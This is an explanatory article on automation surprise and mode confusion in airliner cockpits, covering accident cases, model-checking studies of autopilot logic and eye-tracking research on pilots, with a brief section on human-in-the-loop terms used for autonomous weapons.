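# Automation surprise: how operators lose track of what an automated system is doing, and what that means for autonomous weapons

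## What an automation surprise is and where the idea came from

An automation surprise is an event in which an automated system acts, or fails to act, contrary to what its operator expected. The system is usually working as designed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed the idea while studying airliner cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s, as computers took over more of the routine flying. Others have since applied it to ships, cars, air defence and AI agents.

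Pilots tend to describe such incidents in questions. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?", along with the complaint that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." The list paraphrases what crews and instructors told them and extends an older one by Earl Wiener of the University of Miami. Woods (2015) includes nearly the same questions in slides on newer autonomous systems.

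The usual definition comes from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. An automation surprise is a situation in which a crew is "surprised by actions taken (or not taken) by the autoflight system", meaning an airliner's autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer. Inaction counts because a crew can also be surprised when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent. A manoeuvre that surprises one pilot may be what a colleague expected, so nobody could identify an automation surprise by inspecting the machine alone. In 2017, de Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* narrowed the term to cases where the crew learns of a mismatch between its expectations and the automation only by noticing strange behaviour. Under that definition, a pilot who spots a wrong setting on a display and corrects it before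 the aircraft responds has not had an automation surprise.

### Modes, mental models and observability

Much of the trouble starts with modes, the settings that determine how a system interprets inputs and what it will do next. With caps lock on, for example, the A key types "A" instead of "a". Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight-path angle through one display, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who means the angle but has left the display on vertical speed commands roughly four times the intended rate of descent. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. It requires both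 a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which one input can mean two things.

The system can also make an indirect mode change, which is a change of mode that the operator did not ask for. Its own logic, sensor data or an input meant for something else can trigger the change. A thermostat makes an indirect mode change when it switches from heating to cooling as the afternoon warms up.

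In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after entering a mode called open descent. In this mode the engines go to idle, the automation holds the chosen speed by pitching the nose, and any altitude limits programmed earlier no longer apply. A pilot could select the mode by pulling a knob, but the aircraft also entered it if a pilot dialled in a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous one and already levelling off. According to Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot dialled in a lower altitude without realising how close the aircraft was to the previous one, and so had no reason to look for a change of mode. The crew discovered the change only ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

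The pilot lacked an accurate mental model. A mental model is an operator's working understanding of how a system behaves, which the operator uses to predict what it will do. People who turn a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster have a faulty mental model, because most heaters run at the same rate until the room reaches the set temperature.

The last term, observability, is how easily an operator can tell from the available data what the system is doing and will do. High observability could help an operator correct a faulty model of the system. Displaying a fact on a screen is not enough, because operators may not take it in. The moving map in a modern cockpit has high observability, because a glance at it shows where the aircraft is going next. Woods and Sarter give a very low rating to the mode indications, which are short codes on the main flight display. They judge a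 set of displays by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for.

### When surprises are likely, and how they unfold

Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the machine is doing and will do next is weak. These conditions make surprises more likely but are not part of the definition. The claim is based on pilots' reports, incident records and simulator sessions.

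A system that acts on its own changes how people can make mistakes. With an early word processor, losing track of the mode could cause a problem only once the user pressed something. A crew can program an autoflight system to fly from take-off through landing, so a wrong entry may have no visible effect for a long time, and pilots can err by failing to intervene.

Sarter and Woods looked for gaps in twenty airline pilots' understanding of cockpit automation by having them fly a simulated mission designed to test it. During an aborted take-off, 65 per cent did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling engine thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Some of them could describe the active modes well enough in the debriefing; they had the knowledge but could not apply it in time. This suggests that more classroom teaching would not have fixed the problem. Only four of the twenty managed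 the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four explained that he had been trying to follow standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. The study cannot show how common these errors are among airline pilots, because it tested only twenty people on a part-task simulator.

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) retells the clearest case of weak feedback, a fuel leak that a crew reported to NASA's incident database in 1987. As fuel drained from one side of a three-engine airliner, the autopilot held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further over. All the data were available, but observability was close to nil. The wheel was in plain view of three people, and none of them remarked on it until the flight engineer had noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge and gone back to look at the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds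 out of balance.

Surprises of this kind tend to follow the same course. A mode error or an indirect mode change opens a gap between what the crew expects the system to do and what it will do. The gap has no visible effect at first. Crews generally discover it when the aircraft does something visibly wrong, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than by reading their displays. Only then can they begin to recover, with whatever height and time remain. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) watched pilots deal with disturbances of their flight path in a simulator. The pilots got through the scenario, but the design of the feedback delayed detection, which made the disturbances worse. They seldom stopped to diagnose the cause, in part because they lacked the knowledge and time to do so.

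An automated system sometimes corrects for a problem until it has very little margin left. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

### Where the idea came from

By 1980 it was clear that engineers could automate most of what a flight crew did. In the NASA paper *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked whether they should, and challenged the assumption that automation gets rid of human error. One of their examples was an accident involving the Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner. It had a device that automatically feathered the propeller of a failed engine, turning its blades edge-on to the air, so that a crew could not shut down the wrong engine in the rush after take-off.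 On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, which led to a fatal ditching in the Pacific. Wiener and Curry also complained that autopilots failed too "gracefully". One had disconnected so gently over the Atlantic that a Boeing 707 lost 30,000 feet before its crew recovered.

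In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned such worries into a general argument. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators had gone from running the process to watching a computer run it. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the jobs the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody has planned any support.

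Watching is one of those jobs, and people are bad at it. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if it was installed because it handles more variables faster than a person can, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

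The operator must also take over when something goes wrong, but manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how the plant works. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be a novice again in an emergency. That operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control, much as happened aboard the China Airlines 747 two years later. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

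Bainbridge argued from other people's experiments. Evidence from airline crews came with the "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replaced most of the dials. Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a set of conference slides on the same research, Wiener granted that the equipment worked "as advertised". Physical work had gone down, but the demands of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring were high.

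Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, blamed missing feedback rather than automation itself, as critics did. He compared a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. If an engine weakened, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, while the autopilot would correct just as well without giving any such hint. Norman thought automation was at its worst when it was capable enough to take over routine work but not capable enough to handle every abnormality or keep people informed. He supported his argument with a 1979 crash on Cape Cod in which automation played no part. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and assumed the captain was being silent as usual, when the captain was incapacitated. The case shows that silence can be dangerous without a machine, but it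 is weaker evidence that automation is not to blame, because automation was the source of the silence in Norman's other examples. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to present feedback well.

Woods and Sarter, then both at Ohio State University, added the other two conditions to Norman's point about feedback. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises, observed pilots retraining for glass cockpits, and then ran the simulator experiment with the aborted take-off. They treated crew and machine as one team whose coordination had broken down, and rejected the standard explanations of pilot error and too much automation. Both served on a Federal Aviation Administration team that wrote in its June 1996 report that it "frequently heard about" automation surprises; *Understanding Autoflight* reproduces the passage.

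They most feared what they called a "going sour" accident, a term that began in research on operating rooms. In such an accident, something minor happens from which the crew could have recovered, but people and automation together turn it into a disaster through a series of small misjudgements, omissions and miscommunications. An Eastern Airlines crash near Miami in December 1972, which Wiener and Curry describe, fits the pattern, although it predates the term. On a clear night, a landing-gear light failed to come on. While the crew worked on the bulb, the autopilot disengaged unnoticed, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the ground. Neither an altitude chime nor an ambiguous question from a radar operator alerted the crew to the descent.

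Such accidents look baffling afterwards because all the necessary information was available. Woods and Sarter treat that reaction as a sign that an accident belongs to this type. They think these accidents are rare because skilled people usually interrupt the sequence and because several things have to go wrong together, often when demands on the crew are rising. They left open whether such accidents were becoming a larger share of aviation risk.

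### What the term leaves out

A malfunction occurs when a machine fails to work as its designers intended. Malfunctions can cause surprises, but so can a system that is working as designed, as happened at Bangalore. Pilots can find it hard to tell the difference from the cockpit. Wiener and Curry cite an airliner that turned the wrong way over a checkpoint, and could not determine how much of the fault lay in the hardware, the way the crew had set it up or what they expected it to do. Nearly two thirds of the pilots who described a surprise to de Boer and Dekker named a malfunction among the causes. Citing the reliability of aircraft systems, the researchers interpreted those answers as a sign that the pilots didn't understand the system.

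Overtrust, or complacency, is the attitude of someone who relies on a machine more than its record justifies. Some researchers, notably Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, consider it the main explanation for automation surprises. De Boer and Dekker instead argue that crews fit ambiguous cues into an outdated picture of the situation. Whichever account is right, overtrust is at most a cause of a surprise and not the surprise itself, since an autopilot can also surprise a pilot who has never trusted it.

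Startle is different again. It is a bodily reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang, and can occur without any expectation. An automation surprise requires a mistaken expectation, and a pilot reading an altimeter may recognize it only gradually.

### In, on and out of the loop

In control engineering, a controller compares the actual state of a system with the desired one, corrects the difference, and checks the result. This repeating cycle is called a loop, and a pilot flying by hand is part of it. People debating weapons borrowed the image to describe how much say a person has over each attack.

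With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to choose or approve the target, and a weapon that works this way is semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, which engineers call supervisory control. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can stop it. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action, so the human may be on the loop or out of it.

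Norman and other human-factors writers use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a pilot who merely watches an autopilot and has lost track of what it is doing. The weapons vocabulary describes what a person is permitted and able to do, while Norman's describes what the person knows. An officer who watches over an air-defence battery and can veto its shots is on the loop in the weapons sense, but is out of the loop in Norman's sense if the displays give no usable idea of what the battery is about to do.

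## A missed level-off, traced step by step

A pilot can fall out of the loop in Norman's sense within seconds. This happened to a captain during a NASA experiment in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour simulated flights in the DC-9 and the MD-88. It was one of five scenarios the researchers observed in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center described it in a 1995 paper, "Oops, it didn't arm", and it has since become a standard example. John Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) gives the sequence in detail.

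The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at the rate set on one dial, such as 2,000 feet a minute. In airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps it at the speed set on another dial. In altitude hold, it stays level. A separate setting, altitude capture, makes the aircraft level off at the altitude the crew has dialled in, but only if capture is armed. Otherwise, an aircraft in either climb mode keeps climbing.

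A fourth pitch mode, confusingly labelled ALT CAP, smooths the level-off. The autopilot enters ALT CAP by itself when capture is armed and the aircraft gets close to the chosen altitude. It then disarms capture, because ALT CAP will now stop the climb.

The crew had just abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. During the climb, the captain was also calling for the flaps and slats to be retracted. The times below are counted from when the captain pushed the airspeed button. The "armed" window of the mode display lists what is armed, and a neighbouring window shows the pitch mode. The captain's beliefs are a reconstruction, except for the remark at 5,000 feet.

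| Altitude and time | Input or event | Pitch mode afterwards | "Armed" window | What the captain believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 ft | Captain dials in 5,000 ft, which arms capture, and selects a climb of about 2,000 ft/min | Vertical speed | ALT | The aircraft will stop at 5,000 ft |
| Passing 4,000 ft, 0 s | Captain pushes the airspeed button | Airspeed | ALT | It will climb differently and stop at 5,000 ft |
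| Slightly higher, 3 s | No input; the autopilot begins the level-off | ALT CAP | Blank | No change |
| Same height, 3.1 s | Captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 ft/min | Vertical speed | Blank | It will climb at the new rate and stop at 5,000 ft |
| Passing 5,000 ft | No input | Vertical speed | Blank | "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." |
| Levels at about 5,500 ft | Captain pushes altitude hold and switches off the automatic throttle | Altitude hold | Blank | The aircraft has overshot |

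Turning the wheel at 3.1 seconds cancelled the level-off. Two tenths of a second earlier, while capture was still armed, the same movement would have changed only the rate of climb. The captain's diagnosis was also wrong, because capture had armed correctly at 2,100 feet.

According to an undated slide, *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot wanted a gentler level-off and looked at the altimeter, the climb rate and the mode display before reaching for the wheel. That motive is hard to reconcile with a setting of 4,000 feet a minute, unless the aircraft was already climbing faster. The mode changed while the pilot was reaching, and nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second. But the timing explains only the wrong input. At 4,000 feet a minute, the aircraft needed about 15 more seconds to reach 5,000 feet, and during that time the only sign that the limit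 was gone was an empty window where "ALT" had been.

### Two machines running side by side

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) showed how to look for such traps before a pilot falls into one. It described both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines. A state machine is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each event. An event can be a button press or something in the world, such as the aircraft reaching an altitude.

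Their version of the pilot's model has three states: capture off, capture on and holding altitude. In this model, the arming button switches capture on and off, and the vertical speed and airspeed controls don't affect it. When the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude with capture on, the model moves to holding altitude. The autopilot needs four states because capture can be either armed and waiting or already flying the level-off in ALT CAP.

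Mental models are useful because they leave things out. Most people, for example, drive an automatic car without knowing which gear it is in. A state missing from the pilot's model can cause a surprise only if it changes what happens next. To test for this, an analyst defines a mapping, h, from each autopilot state to the matching state in the pilot's model. Here h maps both "armed" and "ALT CAP" to "capture on". The analyst then starts the autopilot and the pilot's model in matching states and gives both the same events. If they can ever reach an autopilot state s and a pilot's state q for which h(s) ≠ q, the design contains a potential surprise.

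Four events are enough to reach one:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Not armed | Capture off |
| Pilot presses the arming button | Armed | Capture on |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | Capture on |
| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Not armed | Capture on |

When the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet, the pilot believes it is holding altitude, but it keeps climbing. The mismatch between the pilot's mental model and the automation began one event earlier but had no visible effect until now. Under De Boer and Dekker's narrower definition, only the overshoot would count as a surprise.

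### What the model checker found

Anyone can compare two diagrams this small by eye. For larger ones, Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed using a program called a model checker. It works through every state a system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated condition.

He used Murφ, a model checker from Stanford University. Two variables described the autopilot: its pitch mode and whether capture was armed. A third described whether the pilot thought capture was on. Six events could change these variables. The pilot could select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press the arming button, and the aircraft could near the set altitude or reach it. Murφ checked that the pilot thought capture was on if and only if capture was armed or the pitch mode was ALT CAP. It took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium to print the sequence of events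 that had surprised the captain.

This description doesn't include actual speeds, climb rates or altitudes. Rushby also didn't exclude physically impossible sequences, such as nearing the same altitude several times in a row. Leaving them in occasionally causes a false alarm, but it is safe, because a design that shows no mismatch when events can come in any order will show none in the stricter order of a real flight.

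Because Palmer had already reported the flaw, finding it again was more a demonstration than a test. The attempts to repair it are more informative. Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had analysed the same logic by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding its target altitude. ALT CAP would then be only a way of flying the last stretch, and turning the wheel would change the climb without removing the altitude limit.

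Rushby made that change and ran the search again. It no longer found the original surprise, but it found a new one. If the crew pressed altitude hold during the climb, the repaired logic disarmed capture, which was still armed in the pilot's mental model. If a crew had paused at 3,000 feet and then resumed the climb, the aircraft would not have levelled off automatically at 5,000 feet. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might disturb other behaviour, but they had not reported this case.

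Rushby then let altitude hold suspend capture instead of disarming it. The third search found another surprise, in which a pilot pressed the arming button again during ALT CAP to switch capture off, but the aircraft still levelled off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the fourth search found no error. It covered seven states in 41 steps, trying five of the events from all seven states and the arming button from the six in which it worked.

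This clean result depends on changing the pilot's mental model as well as the autopilot. In the final version, pressing the dead button leaves the pilot's belief unchanged too, so the pilot has to know that the button does nothing in ALT CAP, a mode missing from the original model. Rushby said that the best fix was not obvious, and that he did not know how closely his description matched the real aircraft. Even so, a design with two variables produced three surprises, and fixing one had created another. This is one reason to expect surprises to multiply as systems grow, since designers have to check each new mode in combination with all the existing ones.

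Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, and Murφ found numerous errors. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and a pilot who checks it before every action. The errors disappeared, as long as the pilot's belief had to match the machine's state only after the pilot had acted. But this pilot checks the light and acts in a single step, so the mode cannot change in between. The real captain had a tenth of a second to notice the change. Under the single-step assumption, his mistake with the wheel would have disappeared from the results for the original design as well, because a pilot who saw the light go out would have known that capture was off.

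### Design flaws that cause mode confusion

Leveson, a software safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the problem from the other end, by asking which features of a design tend to confuse people. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a paper from her group, list six:

- ambiguous interfaces, where one entry or reading can mean two things
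- inconsistent behaviour, where similar situations call for different actions
- indirect mode changes
- lack of appropriate feedback
- limits on the operator's authority, where the system overrides or ignores a command
- unintended side effects, where an action meant for one purpose also changes something else

The MD-88 logic has several of these design problems. The autopilot entered ALT CAP without a direct command from the pilot, the display gave weak feedback about the change, and adjusting the rate of climb had the side effect of removing the altitude limit. Rushby's last repair, the dead button, also limits the operator's authority.

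Ambiguous interfaces have contributed to fatal crashes. In 1992 an Airbus A320 descended far too steeply near Strasbourg and crashed, killing 87 people. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) attributes this to the confusion between vertical speed and flight-path angle that Sarter and Woods described a year after the crash. The display showed "3.3", meaning 3,300 feet a minute, but the crew intended 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute.

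To see whether analysts could find such flaws in a realistic system, Rodriguez and colleagues modelled the descent logic of a flight management computer, loosely based on the MD-11 and partly invented. In the example, an aircraft descending too fast gets within 750 feet of an altitude where a speed limit applies. The computer changes mode and levels the aircraft until it is three knots below the limit, then resumes the descent. A message about the speed limit appears, but the mode display doesn't change. The group suggested adding "stop descent" and "begin descent" alerts, which would make the indirect mode change easier to notice but wouldn't remove it.

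They also found that two similar messages require different responses from the pilot. When the aircraft is five knots too fast, "add drag" requires the pilot to extend the speed brakes. When it is five knots too slow, "reduce drag" requires no action, and the computer adds thrust by itself if the speed falls another five knots. A pilot who learned from "reduce drag" that the computer would deal with the speed would be wrong to expect the same after "add drag".

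A list like this identifies possible problems, some of which are harmless. Rushby's repaired autopilot still enters ALT CAP indirectly, but it passes his check because the mode change no longer affects anything the pilot relies on. Leveson and Palmer's study of the MD-88 similarly led Leveson's group to conclude that analysts needed both the software specification and a simple model of how the operator sees the system to identify such errors.

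### An exact definition of surprise

The computer scientists Bredereke and Lankenau noticed that researchers were looking for mode confusions without having defined them precisely. Their paper *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002) starts from the motto "The user must not be surprised" and treats the user's mental model as a specification that the machine has to meet. The machine must do everything the model requires and nothing it rules out. For example, after someone dials a number, a telephone may give either a ringing tone or a busy tone, but it must give one of them and must not start ringing itself.

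In their notation, a trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse afterwards. A machine P meets a specification S if traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S). An automation surprise occurs when the machine, as the user perceives it, does not meet the user's mental model in this sense. The second condition covers inaction, which surprised the MD-88 captain. The captain's mental model required the aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet, but it did not. They define a mode confusion as an automation surprise that matters for safety.

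This account differs from Rushby's by including the words "as the user perceives it". People miss sounds, look away and cannot see behind them, so a machine can depart from the user's mental model without immediately surprising anyone. Bredereke and Lankenau's 2004 paper therefore gives four causes of mode confusion: wrong knowledge of the system, a wrong idea of which parts of it matter for safety, a missed observation, and a slip in keeping track. The captain may have had wrong knowledge or missed an observation, and the two call for different remedies.

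Bredereke and Lankenau also require a match in only one direction, whereas Rushby required the pilot's belief and the machine's state to match exactly. They allow the mental model to be vaguer than the machine, because users who know they can't predict what comes next will not be surprised by it. This seems right as an account of surprise, but it makes the absence of surprise a poor measure of control, because an operator with no particular expectations would never be surprised.

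They applied the method to Rolland, a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. The chair switches into obstacle avoidance without a command from the user, who would probably hold the joystick still throughout and then find the chair heading the wrong way once past the obstacle. The designers therefore had the chair return to its original heading after the detour.

### The limits of checking, and later work

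All of this requires someone to write down a mental model. Rushby and his co-authors proposed taking a generic one from training manuals, because they wanted to know whether a design was error-prone, not what a particular pilot thought. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that real users keep learning and forgetting, and that the simplified model they use during a task differs from what they know at other times. Pilots' understanding also varies widely with the situation. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 pilots to explain five events, and the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent depending on the event.

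Rushby replies, in a passage Bredereke and Lankenau quote, that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. If so, a rough mental model is enough to expose those designs. It cannot show that a design is free of surprises, because a clean result applies only to operators whose understanding of the system matches the model. The method also does not cover a pilot who is too busy to attend to the display or who recalls the wrong model.

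The other difficulty is the number of states. Each independent on-off setting doubles it, and a dial with 500 positions multiplies it by 500. Rushby considered tens of millions of states routine, but about 25 on-off settings produce that many. He kept his own example to between 7 and 14 states by leaving out all numbers. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) found that researchers were still running into this "state explosion" because they usually analysed person and machine together at a single level of detail. It recommended checking parts separately and then combining the results. This is harder for people than for software, because the workload of two tasks done together can't be worked out from the workload of each alone. The survey also found few formal models of people working with autonomous systems, where an analyst may have to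 represent both the machine's model of what the person knows and the person's beliefs about what information the machine has.

Several groups have tried to reduce the dependence on a handwritten mental model. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) developed a mathematical approach in parallel with Rushby's. Degani and Heymann later proposed an algorithm that generates the interface and the matching manual from a formal description, so that the model pilots learn would at least be adequate, though they would still have to learn and remember it. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked instead for ambiguities in a specification that could confuse drivers. They flagged 23 transitions that could turn out differently in two systems built from the same specification, and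 52 with ambiguities in what the interface conveyed. Here too, these are only possible problems, and someone has to judge which would mislead a driver.

*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined exhaustive checking with richer simulations to find surprises early in the design process. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) went further and used an algorithm to learn the human model. The algorithm feeds inputs to ACT-R, a program that simulates human perception, memory and decisions in steps of about 50 milliseconds, and builds a small state machine that reproduces the responses. A second program then treats driving as a game between the automation and this simulated person, and searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the person does.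 The strategy is guaranteed to be safe only for behaviour that the learned model contains. The paper proposes checking each strategy against the full simulation and relearning the model where the check fails, but its case study did not yet include this step and used only a simulated driver.

Leveson's group has moved towards a broader hazard analysis that relies on analysts' judgement. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted a method that covers organisations and safety culture as well as software and operators.

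Exhaustively checking a complete system is still not feasible. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a study of small drones, describes formal verification as practical only for well-defined components. The study was motivated in part by a 2022 incident in which a mode switch was followed by connection problems and the pilot of a commercial drone reportedly lost control. The drone hit a crewed aircraft that was fighting a wildfire. The researchers built a tool that runs a drone's software through many different sequences of mode changes, failsafes and handovers between pilot and autopilot, and looks for unsafe results. Such testing can find failures in software far too large for Murφ, but it tries only a sample of the possible sequences, so it cannot show that the rest are safe.

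## How often airline pilots are surprised, and why

To learn how often automation surprises pilots on ordinary flights, and why, researchers have run simulator scenarios designed to surprise them, read incident reports and questioned pilots. Surprised pilots may not have been looking, may not have understood what they saw or may have had too much else to do. Checking a design can show that it could surprise a pilot, but not how often it does or for which of these reasons.

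### What pilots know about the automation

Before their simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Previous experience of a glass cockpit seemed to help. Of the pilots who had it, 42 per cent reported surprises, compared with 72 per cent of those who didn't, but only 19 respondents had it. Pilots who had had trouble with the automation were probably more likely to reply, so all these percentages may be too high.

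Sixty-three reports involved vertical navigation, in which the flight management computer plans and flies the climb or descent. In nine of them, the aircraft did not start descending at the planned point. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

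Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline was using three versions of the software, which required different formats for the same altitude restriction, and the message "Invalid Entry" didn't help pilots find the right format. An analyst studying a single cockpit would have missed this problem, because it came from differences between aircraft.

Sarter and Woods used these complaints to design their experiment. Fourteen of the 20 pilots already flew the 737-300 for an airline, and six had nearly finished training on it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor playing both the other pilot and air traffic control. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, which mostly involved unusual situations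 or predicting what the automation would do next. For example, the experimenters asked how to disengage the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance beams, which a pilot might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots could name all three ways, and seven didn't know any.

The experimenters also tested the aborted take-off by asking each pilot about it just before take-off. Of the 16 who did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, three realised their mistake when asked about it directly, and two others said they would hold the throttle levers back by hand, just in case. In a real aborted take-off, a pilot might feel the levers move and react, so the answers are better evidence of what the pilots knew than of what they would have done.

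Experience reduced some kinds of error. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new targets for it, while only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. But experienced pilots still had gaps in their knowledge of rare situations. Sarter and Woods suggested that when such situations do arise, poor feedback can prevent pilots from noticing that they had misunderstood the system.

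During the final descent, the experimenters also disabled the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. The only sign was that some symbols had disappeared, much like the empty window that the MD-88 captain missed.

### Looking at a mode without understanding it

Sarter later studied this problem again with Randall Mumaw, then at Boeing, and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois. They used eye-tracking equipment to record where pilots were looking, and published the results in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers had planted events that required close attention to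 the automation.

In the results that Sarter (2024) summarises in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, pilots spent on average only 2.5 per cent of their time looking at the mode indications. Each glance lasted about 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. At those averages, a pilot would look at the modes about once every 16 seconds, but not necessarily when a mode had just changed. In another study that Sarter reviews, pilots never visually checked 40 per cent of mode changes.

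Three times during the flight, the researchers made the display show a mode that didn't belong in that situation. Between ten and twelve pilots looked at each false mode, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and only once. However, the false modes had no effect on the aircraft, and a pilot whose altitude and speed are correct has little reason to puzzle over the displayed mode. The test may therefore exaggerate how much pilots would miss when it mattered.

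Another event did have consequences, and it closely resembled the story from the 737 questionnaire. A controller changed the cruise altitude, and entering the new altitude put the automation into a mode that would not start the descent automatically. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode set when it was time to descend. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the wrong mode without correcting it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why it hadn't descended.

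A brighter display might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked at the code, but it would have done less for the nine who did. Those nine may have been thinking about something else, seen what they expected to see, or read the code correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Mumaw and Billman point out that eye movements alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge of each vertical navigation mode after the flight.

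An experimenter took the other pilot's seat, so the participants had no ordinary colleague to catch their mistakes, and real crews might do better. Sarter notes that most eye-tracking studies have followed one pilot at a time, although airliners have two, and that the pilot who isn't flying looks at the mode indications more often.

### What sets surprises off on real flights

The experimenters planted these events, so their results can't show how surprises arise in ordinary service. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) instead used voluntary, confidential reports that aviation staff send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Among the 2012 reports from US airline crews, 558 mentioned the automation, and 234 of those described a surprise.

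In 149 of these cases, or 64 per cent, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Only ten were unexpected mode changes with no further effect. Crews in service, like the MD-88 captain, mostly discovered the problem from what the aircraft did.

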